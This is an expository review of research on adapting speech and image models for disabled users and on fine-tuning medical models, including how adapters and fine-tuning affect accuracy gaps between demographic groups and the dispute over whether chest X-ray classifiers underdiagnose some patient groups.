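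The team collected nearly 38 hours of recordings. They trained a small version of Whisper on ordinary Czech, then on ordinary Czech that they had distorted to resemble the speaker's voice, and finally on the speaker's own recordings. The character error rate fell from 94% to 43% in scripted conversations and from 153% to 64% in spontaneous ones.

These transcripts are still poor by ordinary standards, but few people understand the speaker any better from sound alone. On 25 recordings of one to three words, the system had a character error rate of 57%. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and listeners who did not know the speaker averaged 118% (the rate can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors). The best listener, at 42%, was one of the researchers. The assistants can normally also read lips and ask questions, so the test does not show that the system could replace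 them. The speaker finds the system useful but says it has trouble with the names of rockets.

Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, describe a system that Paulo Condado built for himself. Condado is a researcher with cerebral palsy, and strangers have trouble understanding his speech. He used a webcam's microphone to record 765 passages in Portuguese, totaling 3 hours and 22 minutes, and trained LoRA adapters for the Whisper speech recognition model on a desktop computer. Fernando Lobo then wrote 100 test sentences without having seen the training text, and Condado recorded them on a different day. The adapters reduced Whisper large-v3's word error rate on these sentences from 30.4% to 12.4%. For a smaller version of Whisper that runs on cheaper hardware, the rate fell from 49.2% to 17.0%.

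Condado now uses the system through a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice after about two seconds. He has used it to order coffee and to explain research ideas to a colleague. It works noticeably worse in noisy places because he made all the recordings in a quiet office.

These results come from motivated people who finished the work, so they show what adaptation can achieve but not how often it would succeed for others who tried.

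### One model for many impaired speakers

A developer can also fine-tune one shared model on recordings from many people with impaired speech, so that new users don't have to record anything. Google's Project Euphonia and the Speech Accessibility Project have collected such recordings from hundreds to thousands of people. Euphonia's researchers also built models for individual speakers, some of which recognized short phrases more accurately than human listeners did.

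The Speech Accessibility Project's competitions test systems on speakers who are absent from the training data. The 2025 winners fine-tuned Parakeet and reached a word error rate of 8%. For the 2026 competition, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned another version of Parakeet on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people. Their best entry had a character error rate of 7.81% on the first hidden test set, compared with 15.26% for the organisers' baseline. Its word error rate of 11.69% is not directly comparable with the 2025 result.

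They also examined which speakers benefited from fine-tuning. The table covers speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. It groups the speakers by how many characters Whisper got wrong and shows Parakeet's character error rate for each group before and after fine-tuning.

| Whisper's error rate | Speakers | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
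| 5 to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15 to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Shared fine-tuning helped the most severely affected speakers most, and it did not worsen average results for any group. But the model still got almost a third of the characters wrong when transcribing the most severely affected speakers. The improvement is strong evidence for shared fine-tuning as a first step, but with that many errors remaining, some users would need further adaptation.

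The evidence is mostly indirect on how much a shared model improves for a person when their own recordings are used to train it. On new sentences, fine-tuning removed 46% of Parakeet's errors for people who were in the training data and 35% for people who were not. This suggests that people benefit from having their recordings in the training data, even if they supply only a small share of it. However, the test recordings for people in the training data came from the same sessions as their training recordings, which may exaggerate the benefit.

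The Hungarian case shows the risk of relying on other people's speech. Muller and colleagues tested a version of another recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, that had been trained on ten languages and several collections of dysarthric speech. It got 49.5% of characters wrong when transcribing the man's speech, compared with 43.6% for the public version without that extra training. An adapter trained on his own voice reduced the error rate to about 28%.

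Training on a single person's speech also has limits. When Nadrchal and colleagues skipped training on other people's Czech, results on scripted conversations barely changed, but the error rate in spontaneous ones rose from 64% to 95%. A model therefore works best when it learns the language from many speakers and the voice from the user's own recordings.

### Photographs taken by blind people

Image tools also work less well on photographs taken by blind users. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP, a model design that matches images with text. Each version had to pick the name of the object in a photograph from a list. Accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on photographs from blind and low-vision people than on pictures from the web. The gap was 6.7 points for the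 best version and 22.8 for the worst.

Poor photo quality caused part of the gap. In one collection, bad lighting lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, blur by 11 and an unusual camera angle by 9. The effects add up when a photograph has several faults.

CLIP recognised everyday objects in 58.9% of clear photographs, but recognised objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille devices, in only 41.8%. Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of three huge training collections and found that these assistive objects appeared 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones. The imbalance was almost the same in two of the collections even though one has nearly six times as many captions as the other, so collecting more data from the web is unlikely to fix it.

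Blind people often describe things by touch, but CLIP was also 7 points more accurate when a description gave an object's colour ("yellow mug") than when it gave its material ("plastic cup"). The captions mentioned colours about four times as often as materials.

A few examples of each object helped a great deal. In this method, CLIP turns five photographs of a guide cane into five lists of numbers, and the software averages them:

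profile of the cane = (features of photo 1 + … + features of photo 5) / 5

The software makes a profile for every other object in the same way, then labels a new photograph with the name of the object whose profile is closest. The model's weights don't change, so the user doesn't have to wait for training.

| | Object alone, no examples | Object alone, five examples | Cluttered scene, no examples | Cluttered scene, five examples |
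|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that assist blind people | 41.8% | 86.2% | 25.8% | 54.5% |
| Other objects | 58.9% | 88.3% | 50.9% | 69.1% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 17.1 | 2.1 | 25.1 | 14.6 |

Accuracy rose for both kinds of object, so neither was made worse to narrow the gap. But in cluttered scenes, which are closer to daily life, the software still misidentified almost half the assistive objects, and using 40 examples did not close the gap. The method also works only for things that someone has already photographed, so it can help a blind person find their own cane but not identify an unfamiliar packet in a shop.

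Garg and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models still have trouble with flawed photographs taken by blind users. Their test covered only shop products, so it does not show whether newer models recognise Braille devices better than CLIP did.

### What personal models ask of their users

Condado and Lobo point out that someone with ordinary speech can use Whisper straight away, while someone with a speech disability must first do hours of work. For the Karlsruhe speaker, recording took a lot of effort and required long breaks. Users can record less if they accept a less accurate model. In the Hungarian case, five minutes of speech lowered the character error rate from 29.5% to 22.5%, ten minutes to 18.9% and thirty to 14.2%. A sensible service would start with a short session and collect the rest through corrections during use. It might also need fresh recordings occasionally, since a progressive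 disease can change a person's voice.

Recordings of impaired speech can also reveal a person's health, so Europe's limits on health data apply to them. The Karlsruhe app sends everything the speaker says to a cloud server. Condado's app sends it over an encrypted connection to a computer he controls, which is better for privacy. But Condado is an experienced programmer. The published instructions require someone in the household to follow them, and nobody has yet shown that a family without his expertise can.

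People with the most severe impairments gain the most from adaptation, but they also find it hardest to record the data for it. The Czech system depended on researchers who ran 137 sessions with one speaker. Few hospitals or charities could offer that to everyone who needs it. Users whose language has little recorded speech of any kind would also start from an even weaker base model.

The usual way to adapt a speech tool to a user is to record them reading sentences aloud and use the text as the label for each recording. People whose aphasia affects reading or word-finding may say something different from the text, and a helper would then have to transcribe every recording. For many of these users, it is more practical to improve the shared models and add safeguards against invented text.

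Personal adaptation is also a poor way to close racial gaps in speech recognition. African American English is a dialect shared by millions of people, not a speech impairment. Asking each speaker to record an hour of speech would make them make up for a shortage in the companies' training data. The Stanford researchers instead recommended that companies train on more varied speech, including African American English.

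## The case for fine-tuning general models on medical data

The low-rank adapters that fit a speech recogniser to one person's voice can also fit a general model to a whole field, such as medicine. Most language models were trained on the open internet, which mixes sound medical advice with rumour and stereotype, and many image models were trained on photographs of everyday objects. Advocates of fine-tuning argue that such models fail some patients because their training data contained too little medicine and too much of the web. They therefore recommend that developers continue training the models on journals, guidelines, scans and patient records.

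In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues tested how much the choice of training text matters. They trained nine language models from scratch, one for each combination of three model designs and three datasets, using the same amount of text each time. One dataset, HC4, consists mostly of scientific papers, many of them biomedical, and the other two are general text. The models then completed the openings of Wikipedia articles about people, and software rated the tone of each completion. The HC4 models did not differ significantly from Wikipedia in tone for either sex, but some models trained on general text did for men. The HC4 models were also generally more neutral than Wikipedia about ethnic groups.

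So training text affects how a model describes people. But scientific papers are neutral in tone about almost everything, and a neutral biography is weak evidence that a model would treat two patients alike.

### Three ways to fine-tune

Full fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and adjusts all of them on medical examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, is the method behind the speech adapters, and trains only the two thin matrices in *W* + *B* × *A*. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, that means *r* × (*d* + *k*) weights. The developer chooses *r*, the rank, which is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*. At the same rank, the saving grows with the size of the matrix. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, has matrices with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns. For one of them, the counts are:

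full fine-tuning: 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights

LoRA with rank 4: 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 weights

LoRA trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*, which together have less than 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would train. *B* starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. After training, the developer can add *B* × *A* to the original weights, *W*, so the model runs as fast as before.

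In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low rank limits how far fine-tuning can change a model, and training might use that limited capacity to fit the majority group. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) reports that lower ranks widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups. But Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on image and language tasks and found isolated cases of harm but no consistent pattern. *FairLoRA* (2024) found no consistent pattern either, even at the lowest rank it tested. LoRA therefore does not seem to harm minority groups in general, though it may in a particular model.

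For images, developers can also keep the whole encoder fixed and train only a small network that turns the encoder's features into diagnoses.

### What hospital records add

Medical data includes both journal articles and the notes that doctors and nurses write about patients, and these notes have their own biases. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi and Alleva, 2026) studies notes in which clinicians use stigmatising language about some patients and flattering language about others. Suppose doctors more often write that a patient "claims" to be in pain when the patient is Black, and then prescribe less. A model fine-tuned on those notes may lose a stereotype it learned from web text but learn the doctors' bias.

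The labels can be biased too. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which nurses' urgency scores differed by patients' sex, race, language and insurance. Fine-tuning a model to reproduce such scores teaches it those differences. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) found that the strength of a model's gender stereotypes depended on which dataset developers had used to adapt it.

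Removing loaded language from the notes before training is difficult. Landi and Alleva trained a detector that scored 0.96 out of 1 on obstetrics and gynaecology notes, on a measure that counts both missed phrases and false alarms, but it scored below 0.70 on another hospital's records. Professionals also write nearly all of this text, and Google's medical model MedGemma is less accurate when questions are phrased in patients' own words.

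### Three adapters on one X-ray model

If medical adaptation reduced group gaps by itself, better adaptation should reduce them further. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, tested this on Rad-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. They kept its encoder fixed and trained three classifiers on top, using 332,249 images from the public MIMIC-CXR collection:

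- **No adapter.** A single linear layer reads the encoder's final summary of the image, a list of 768 numbers.
- **Small network.** A network with 598,280 weights transforms that summary first.
- **Attention pooling.** A network with 37.8 million weights draws on features of separate patches of the image, taken from four of the encoder's twelve layers, and learns which patches matter for each finding.

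They resampled the test images so that each demographic group was equally represented and each disease was as common as before. This meant that differences in group size or disease rates could not produce a gap. The table shows AUROCs for the eight findings.

| Finding | No adapter | Small network | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.772 | 0.786 | 0.808 |
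| Consolidation (fluid-filled lung tissue) | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.828 |
| Lung lesion | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0.817 |
| No finding | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.840 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| Pneumonia | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.940 |
| Support devices | 0.816 | 0.847 | 0.883 |

Attention pooling performed best on every row, and its 95% confidence intervals never overlapped with those of the version without an adapter. Gupta and colleagues also compared each group's AUROC with the overall figure, by race, sex and whether the X-ray showed the chest from the front or the side, and these gaps did not reliably shrink. Attention pooling narrowed the racial gap for lung lesions, but for pneumonia, where it brought one of the largest gains in accuracy, it left consistently larger differences between racial groups.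 The gaps for pleural effusion and pneumothorax hardly depended on the adapter. Only the gaps between front and side views shrank fairly steadily as the adapters grew.

The amount of racial information in the features did not explain the gaps either. A simple classifier could predict patients' race from the attention-pooling features with an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 from the small network's features. When Gupta and colleagues pooled only early encoder layers, race became harder to predict (0.86 to 0.88), yet these versions had the largest gaps.

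This is good evidence that higher accuracy does not guarantee smaller gaps between groups. It is weaker evidence about which adapter a hospital should choose, because the images came from one dataset and AUROC does not show how many sick patients each version would miss at the threshold used in practice.

The steadier result for camera views is similar to one in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), which fine-tuned two other chest X-ray models. Balancing the training data across types of image raised accuracy for those types by about 3 percentage points, while balancing it across demographic groups had less effect. A plausible reason is that a side view looks very different from a front view, whereas pneumonia looks much the same in men and women.

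### Medical and general language models compared

The simplest test for language models is to compare medical models with general ones. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) tested eight models on short patient descriptions, changing only the patient's race and gender. The models had to decide on pain medication, specialist referrals and scans, and rate statements about patients.

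The medical models did no better than the general ones. Palmyra-Med was more likely to recommend medication for cancer pain to Hispanic women than to four other groups. Meditron was less likely to recommend pain medication to Hispanic women for three of the five kinds of pain. GPT-4, a general model, favoured Hispanic women after surgery. Meditron is the most informative case because its developers built it from Llama 2, a general model that Poulain and colleagues also tested and did not single out for concern.

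But these differences appeared only when the team compared groups two at a time. Eight groups make 28 pairs for each model and kind of pain, so one or two pairs should differ significantly by chance. The team found no significant differences when it tested all the groups at once.

A follow-up with newer models, *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024), found larger differences. For OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3, the probability of recommending a scan differed by more than 15 percentage points between groups in six of ten cases. The general models Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 showed differences that large in two of ten. Yet Meditron, which was the most sensitive to identity on pain medication, never varied by more than 2 points on scans. Medical training evidently does not shift a model's sensitivity to identity in the same direction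 on every task.

*Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of fine-tuning, because it tested Llama 3 before and after training LoRA adapters on each task. One task used medical exam questions about patients of a particular ethnic group. The question counts in the table are inferred from the percentages the paper reports.

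| Patients in the question | Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 | 60% | 86% |
| Asian | 50 | 56% | 62% |
| Hispanic | 25 | 52% | 52% |
| White | 50 | 66% | 76% |
| All | 175 | 59% | 71% |

The average score rose by 12 percentage points, with the largest gain on questions about Black patients. Scores on questions about Hispanic patients did not improve, so the gap between the best and worst group grew from 14 points to 34. The Hispanic figure is rough because it is based on only 25 questions, but someone who saw only the average in the bottom row would have no reason to look for a problem.

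Fine-tuning on 5,000 hospital notes gave a worse result. Llama 3's accuracy at predicting who would die within a year fell from 73% to 68%. Among patients who survived, the original model rated Black patients "low risk" 4.2 percentage points less often than White patients, and fine-tuning widened that difference to 9.4 points.

A gap between groups can also grow because fine-tuning has made a model more accurate. In another task, Llama 3 had to tell from a conversation whether someone had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or neither. Before fine-tuning, it diagnosed everyone with schizophrenia, so the racial gap was zero. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 33% to 49%, but it was then 4.5 percentage points less likely to classify healthy Black participants correctly than healthy White ones.

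Aljohani and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they fine-tuned a model for one narrow task. They had ten open models score the urgency of children's emergency visits, then added one detail to each case, such as the family's insurance or need for an interpreter. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, changed its score 16.0% of the time. After fine-tuning on about 117,000 triage cases, it changed its score 5.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the ten. Several models with broad medical training made large changes more often than the fine-tuned model. *Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning generally made answers more stable when race or gender changed, though some sensitivity remained.

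This suggests that training on the exact task helps more than training on general medical text, but it does not show that the triage scores are fair. The fine-tuned model learned from nurses' scores, and an identity-swap test only compares the model's own scores across versions of the same case. If nurses had underrated a condition that is common in one group, the model could repeat their error in every version and still pass the test.

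### Fine-tuning for fairness itself

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards average accuracy, so some researchers have changed what it rewards. Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *FairTune*, start from the problem that also limits GroupDRO: a large network can memorise its training images, so the gap appears only on new patients. FairTune therefore uses a separate validation set to decide which parts of the model to change:

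1. An image model has 12 layers with three components each. The software picks a combination of the 36 components to train and freezes the rest.
2. It fine-tunes the chosen components in the ordinary way.
3. It measures the AUROC of the worst-served group on the validation set.
4. It uses the result to pick another combination, and after many trials keeps the best.

Dutt and colleagues made 14 comparisons across seven medical image datasets. On average, the worst-served group's AUROC rose from 0.767 with full fine-tuning to 0.831 with FairTune, and the gap between groups fell from 0.046 to 0.036. The worst-served group did better in all 14 comparisons, but the gap widened in four. FairTune therefore passes the max-min test more convincingly than the equality test. It also needs more computing time. On one skin dataset, the search took 48 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14 for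 carefully tuned full fine-tuning.

They also ran the same search with average AUROC as the goal. These are averages over five of the datasets:

| Method | Overall AUROC | Worst-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.785 | 0.751 | 0.037 |
| Search for the best average | 0.835 | 0.804 | 0.050 |
| Search for the best worst group | 0.847 | 0.822 | 0.034 |

Searching for the best average performance also helped the worst-served group, but it helped other groups more. Choosing based on performance for the worst-served group gave better results on all three measures.

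Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, fine-tune models that write a report on a chest X-ray. Their method resembles adversarial training: while the LoRA adapters learn to write accurate reports, they also learn to remove signs of age, sex and race from the model's internal features. Bhosale and colleagues judge the results mainly by a combined score:

equity-scaled score = overall score / (1 + gap)

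FairLLaVA had the best such score in seven of 12 comparisons on MIMIC-CXR. But the formula can rank a model higher even when its reports are far worse. A model that scores 30 with a gap of 4 gets 6.0, while one that scores 10 with a gap of 0.5 gets 6.7.

The plain gaps between groups are more informative. One measure scores reports out of 100 based on the number of clinically significant errors. Bhosale and colleagues used it to compare age groups among patients of the same race and sex, and found a gap of 12.9 points for FairLLaVA and 17.3 for LLaVA-Rad, an earlier medical model. The racial gap, calculated the same way, was 4.8 points for FairLLaVA and 6.3 for LLaVA-Rad. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, the equity-scaled scores imply that the age gap barely changed, from roughly 32 points to 31. FairLLaVA therefore narrows some gaps without lowering overall quality, but a large age gap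 remains.

Poulain and colleagues' follow-up instead trains a language model to prefer answers that do not depend on identity:

1. A teacher model, Google's Gemini, answers a medical question that does not mention the patient's identity.
2. Software adds a randomly chosen race and gender to the question.
3. The model in training answers the new question twice.
4. Software measures which answer is closer in meaning to the teacher's and marks it as preferred.
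5. LoRA fine-tuning makes the preferred answer more likely than the other.

The last step minimises:

loss = −log σ(β × *p* − β × *q* − γ)

Here *p* and *q* are the average log-probabilities per token (a word or part of a word) of the preferred answer and the other one, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets β and γ. The loss is small when the preferred answer is more likely than the other by a clear margin.

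With about 1,500 questions, this method reduced the differences between groups for all four models, and Meditron's differences on pain medication were no longer significant. Accuracy on 500 biomedical questions did not fall much. The method worked almost as well when each model acted as its own teacher, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from practice at ignoring irrelevant details. But it rewards agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher undertreats everyone's pain, the model would consistently do the same. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) addresses a related problem, prejudice in the human preferences that developers use for training. It adds fairness constraints to the model that learns those preferences. This reduced biased answers in three language models, though not on medical tasks.

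### When fine-tuning helps a group

Medical fine-tuning is most likely to help a group when the general model lacked knowledge about that group and the new data supply it with accurate labels. The dermatology models that Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned on biopsy-confirmed images of light and dark skin are an example. When the new data include few people from a group, or repeat mistakes made by the group's doctors, fine-tuning can improve average performance without improving performance for that group.

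Developers cannot tell from a model's medical training or overall accuracy whether fine-tuning will narrow or widen the gaps between groups. They need to compare each group's results before and after fine-tuning, separately for each diagnosis, because the same adapter narrowed one racial gap in Gupta and colleagues' test and widened another. They should choose between versions by the worst-served group's results, and take the test labels from biopsies or other evidence that does not depend on the judgements the model was trained to reproduce.

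## Whether the chest X-ray gap lies in the model or in the test

Developers who retrain or fine-tune a model to close a group gap assume that the model causes the gap. The gap may instead come from the test data, if the patients in one group are younger, have different diseases or have less accurate labels. Researchers have argued about this since 2021, mostly over chest X-rays. They agree that the models wrongly classified patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others, but they disagree about the cause, and so about whether a better model would help.

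### The 2021 study

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on three public collections: 371,858 images from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), 223,648 from Stanford (CheXpert) and 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (ChestX-ray14). They also trained on all three together, a total of 707,626 images. The models received only the images, with no details about the patients.

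The team focused on the "no finding" label and compared how often the models gave it to sick patients in each group. They used one threshold for everyone, chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms.

In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection with available data on race and insurance, the models missed illness more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The miss rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. CheXpert and the combined collection showed the same pattern for sex and age.

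In the NIH data, the models missed illness most often in men and in patients over 80, though the figure for the over-80s was based on very few images. The NIH hospital admits only people whose illnesses its researchers are studying. The dataset's labels also cover different diseases, so "no finding" does not mean quite the same thing there.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured how often the models labelled healthy people as sick. The groups with more missed illness had fewer of these false alarms. A model that was simply less accurate for a group should make more errors of both kinds, so the team concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these patients. They suggested that the models were amplifying a bias already present in doctors' diagnoses.

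By another measure, the gap reversed. Among the patients whom the models declared healthy, a smaller share of the young than of the old were actually sick. A made-up example shows how both results can hold:

| | Sick patients | Sick, declared healthy | Healthy, declared healthy | Share of sick patients missed | Share of "healthy" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 young patients | 20 | 6 | 72 of 80 | 30% | 8% |
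| 100 older patients | 70 | 14 | 21 of 30 | 20% | 40% |

A sick young patient is more likely to be missed, but a young patient with a clean result has less reason to doubt it.

### One threshold, two groups

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker objected that the groups differed in their make-up, their disease rates and perhaps the quality of their labels. In CheXpert, 7% of images of White women over 40 were labelled "no finding", compared with 15% for White women under 40. For Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%. They argued that a single threshold should be expected to produce unequal error rates when groups differ this much.

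Suppose a model scores each patient in two small groups, A and B, from 0 to 100 for illness and flags everyone who scores at least 50. Each score in group B is 20 points lower than the matching score in group A.

| | Scores of sick patients | Scores of healthy patients | Sick patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95, 85, 75, 65, 45 | 60, 40, 35, 30, 25 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
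| Group B | 75, 65, 55, 45, 25 | 40, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Within each group, the sick patient scores higher in 24 of the 25 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.96 for both groups. Yet the model misses more illness and raises fewer false alarms in group B, the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. Lowering group B's threshold to 30 would give each group one miss and one false alarm, without retraining.

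The two error rates move in opposite directions, which is evidence against random noise but does not explain why group B's scores are lower. People in group B may have milder illness, or the model may have learned from doctors who overlooked illness in people like them.

Real chest X-ray models behave much like this example. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) examined the "no finding" label in MIMIC-CXR. At a fixed threshold, an ordinary model wrongly declared sick Black patients healthy more often than sick White patients, but it also correctly recognised a larger share of healthy Black patients than of healthy White patients. AUROC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the groups. However, every model had a much lower AUROC for older patients.

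### Errors that the test shares with the training data

Bernhardt and colleagues' other objection is label bias. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test images, so any mistakes doctors made about a group would appear in both. Suppose 100 people in a group are sick and doctors missed 20 of them. A model that finds all 100 will appear to raise 20 false alarms, while one that repeats the doctors' mistakes will get a perfect score.

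Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the measured gap can prove underdiagnosis only if the test labels are trustworthy. But the training labels come from the same reports, so they should be trustworthy too, and the model would have had no biased labels to learn from. The labels were also noisy. When radiologists checked a sample from CheXpert, the software's "no finding" labels had an F1 score, which combines missed and false labels, of only 0.76 out of 1.

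Illnesses missing from the test labels are a good reason to distrust the size of the gap, but they don't explain its direction well. They would make a fair model appear to raise more false alarms in the neglected groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in those groups, and more misses among patients whose labels did record a disease. If doctors also overlooked some illnesses in those groups, the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

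A second critical letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues, 2022), also appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both letters. In their original paper, they had already called for equal underdiagnosis rates even where disease rates differ, arguing that a model that misses more illness in one group disadvantages that group whatever the reason.

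The team had also argued against separate thresholds because estimates for small groups are imprecise, every added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, and people do not always report their race consistently. They conceded that separate thresholds could easily equalise underdiagnosis alone, but false alarm rates would then be unequal. They had accepted the critics' principle in one case, leaving patients on Medicare out of the insurance comparison because Medicare mostly covers older people, but they made no such allowance for age when comparing races.

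The two sides were partly answering different questions. A sick patient sent home is harmed just as much whether the cause is a badly set threshold or a biased label. But a hospital can change a threshold in an afternoon, while correcting the labels requires experts to reread the images.

### Rebalancing the test set

The critics then ran the comparison themselves in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). They trained models on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and chose each threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% across all patients. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients were on average two to five years younger than the others, and 38% of their images showed no finding, compared with 29% for White patients.

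To remove such differences, Glocker and colleagues rebalanced the test set without changing the model. They drew images at random from the original set, some more than once and others not at all, so that White, Asian and Black patients were equally represented and had similar ages and disease rates. If the gap shrinks in the rebalanced set, the mix of patients caused at least part of it.

The table shows the share of sick patients whom the models missed. For "no finding", these are patients who had at least one of the diseases but whom the models classified as healthy.

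| Label and collection | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Rebalanced | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| No finding, CheXpert | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Rebalanced | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| | Rebalanced | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | Original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
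| | Rebalanced | 22% | 20% | 28% |

Rebalancing removed nearly all of the racial gap for "no finding", the label at the centre of the dispute, but almost none of it for pleural effusion. After rebalancing, the AUROC for pleural effusion in CheXpert was lower for Black patients (0.85) than for White (0.87) or Asian patients (0.88), so the model was worse at recognising the condition in Black patients. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients had the highest AUROC of the three groups, which suggests that a different threshold could close the gap there.

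Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images. On MIMIC-CXR, the Boston and Stanford models both classified 25% of sick Black patients and 19% of sick White patients as healthy. The researchers took this as a sign that the make-up of the test set caused the gap. The match is suggestive, but doctors at both hospitals may have overlooked the same illnesses in the same groups, and models trained on similar mistakes would also produce similar results.

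Balancing the diseases alone may not be enough to remove the gap. Sutariya and Petersen's *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's results across groups, includes a test on MIMIC-CXR that sampled up to 35 images per label from each of five racial groups, for 11 labels. The racial gap for "no finding" was still significant, possibly because the sampling did not match the groups by age.

Rebalancing the test set also makes its mix of patients different from the one the hospital actually sees. In the hospital's actual mix, the model still missed 25% of sick Black patients and 19% of sick White patients.

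### Why a perfect model can score unequally

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analysed the problem mathematically in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They considered the best possible model, which returns the true probability of disease given the information it has. Using this model did not guarantee equal results for every group in any of the situations they studied.

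Suppose that a model finds 95% of severe pneumonias and 60% of mild ones, whoever the patient is. In group A, 80% of cases are severe, and in group B, 40% are:

sensitivity in group A = 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

sensitivity in group B = 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%

The gap is 14 points, although the model treats patients with equally severe illness alike. Pfohl and colleagues propose a check that separates the two causes:

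unexplained difference = the group's result − the whole population's result, reweighted to the group's mix

Reweighting everyone to group B's mix of severe and mild cases gives a detection rate of 74%, the same as group B's actual rate, so the difference in severity explains the whole gap. If the model had found only 65% of the cases in group B, 9 percentage points of the gap would remain unexplained.

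Their analysis also shows that a higher disease rate in one group does not by itself change sensitivity or the false-positive rate if sick patients look the same in both groups, healthy patients do too, and the model cannot tell the groups apart. These rates diverge when illness looks different in the two groups, or when the model can infer a patient's group from the image, as chest X-ray models often can.

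The model may still be at fault when the unexplained difference is zero. For example, it might find only 60% of mild pneumonias because its training data contained too few of them. Better data would raise that to 80%, and group B would benefit most, but the check would still return zero. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the check alongside ordinary results by group. They tested it on simulated and census data, not on medical images.

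They also warn that neither kind of comparison is reliable if the data leave out some patients in an unknown way. MIMIC-CXR has this problem. According to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so any comparison by race excludes about 100,000 images from people treated only in the emergency department.

### Radiologists as a yardstick

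If illness is harder to see in some groups, radiologists should miss more of it in those groups too. Yang and colleagues compared the foundation model CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled directly. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists, or better, at detecting pleural effusion, lung opacity and an enlarged central chest, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94. But its gaps by sex, age and race were larger than the radiologists' gaps.

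This comparison is better evidence against the model than a gap measured on its own, because CheXzero and the radiologists read the same images and the labels did not come from report-reading software. It does not settle whether thresholds explain the gap, because CheXzero used one threshold for everyone, while a radiologist can look more closely at a young patient's X-ray.

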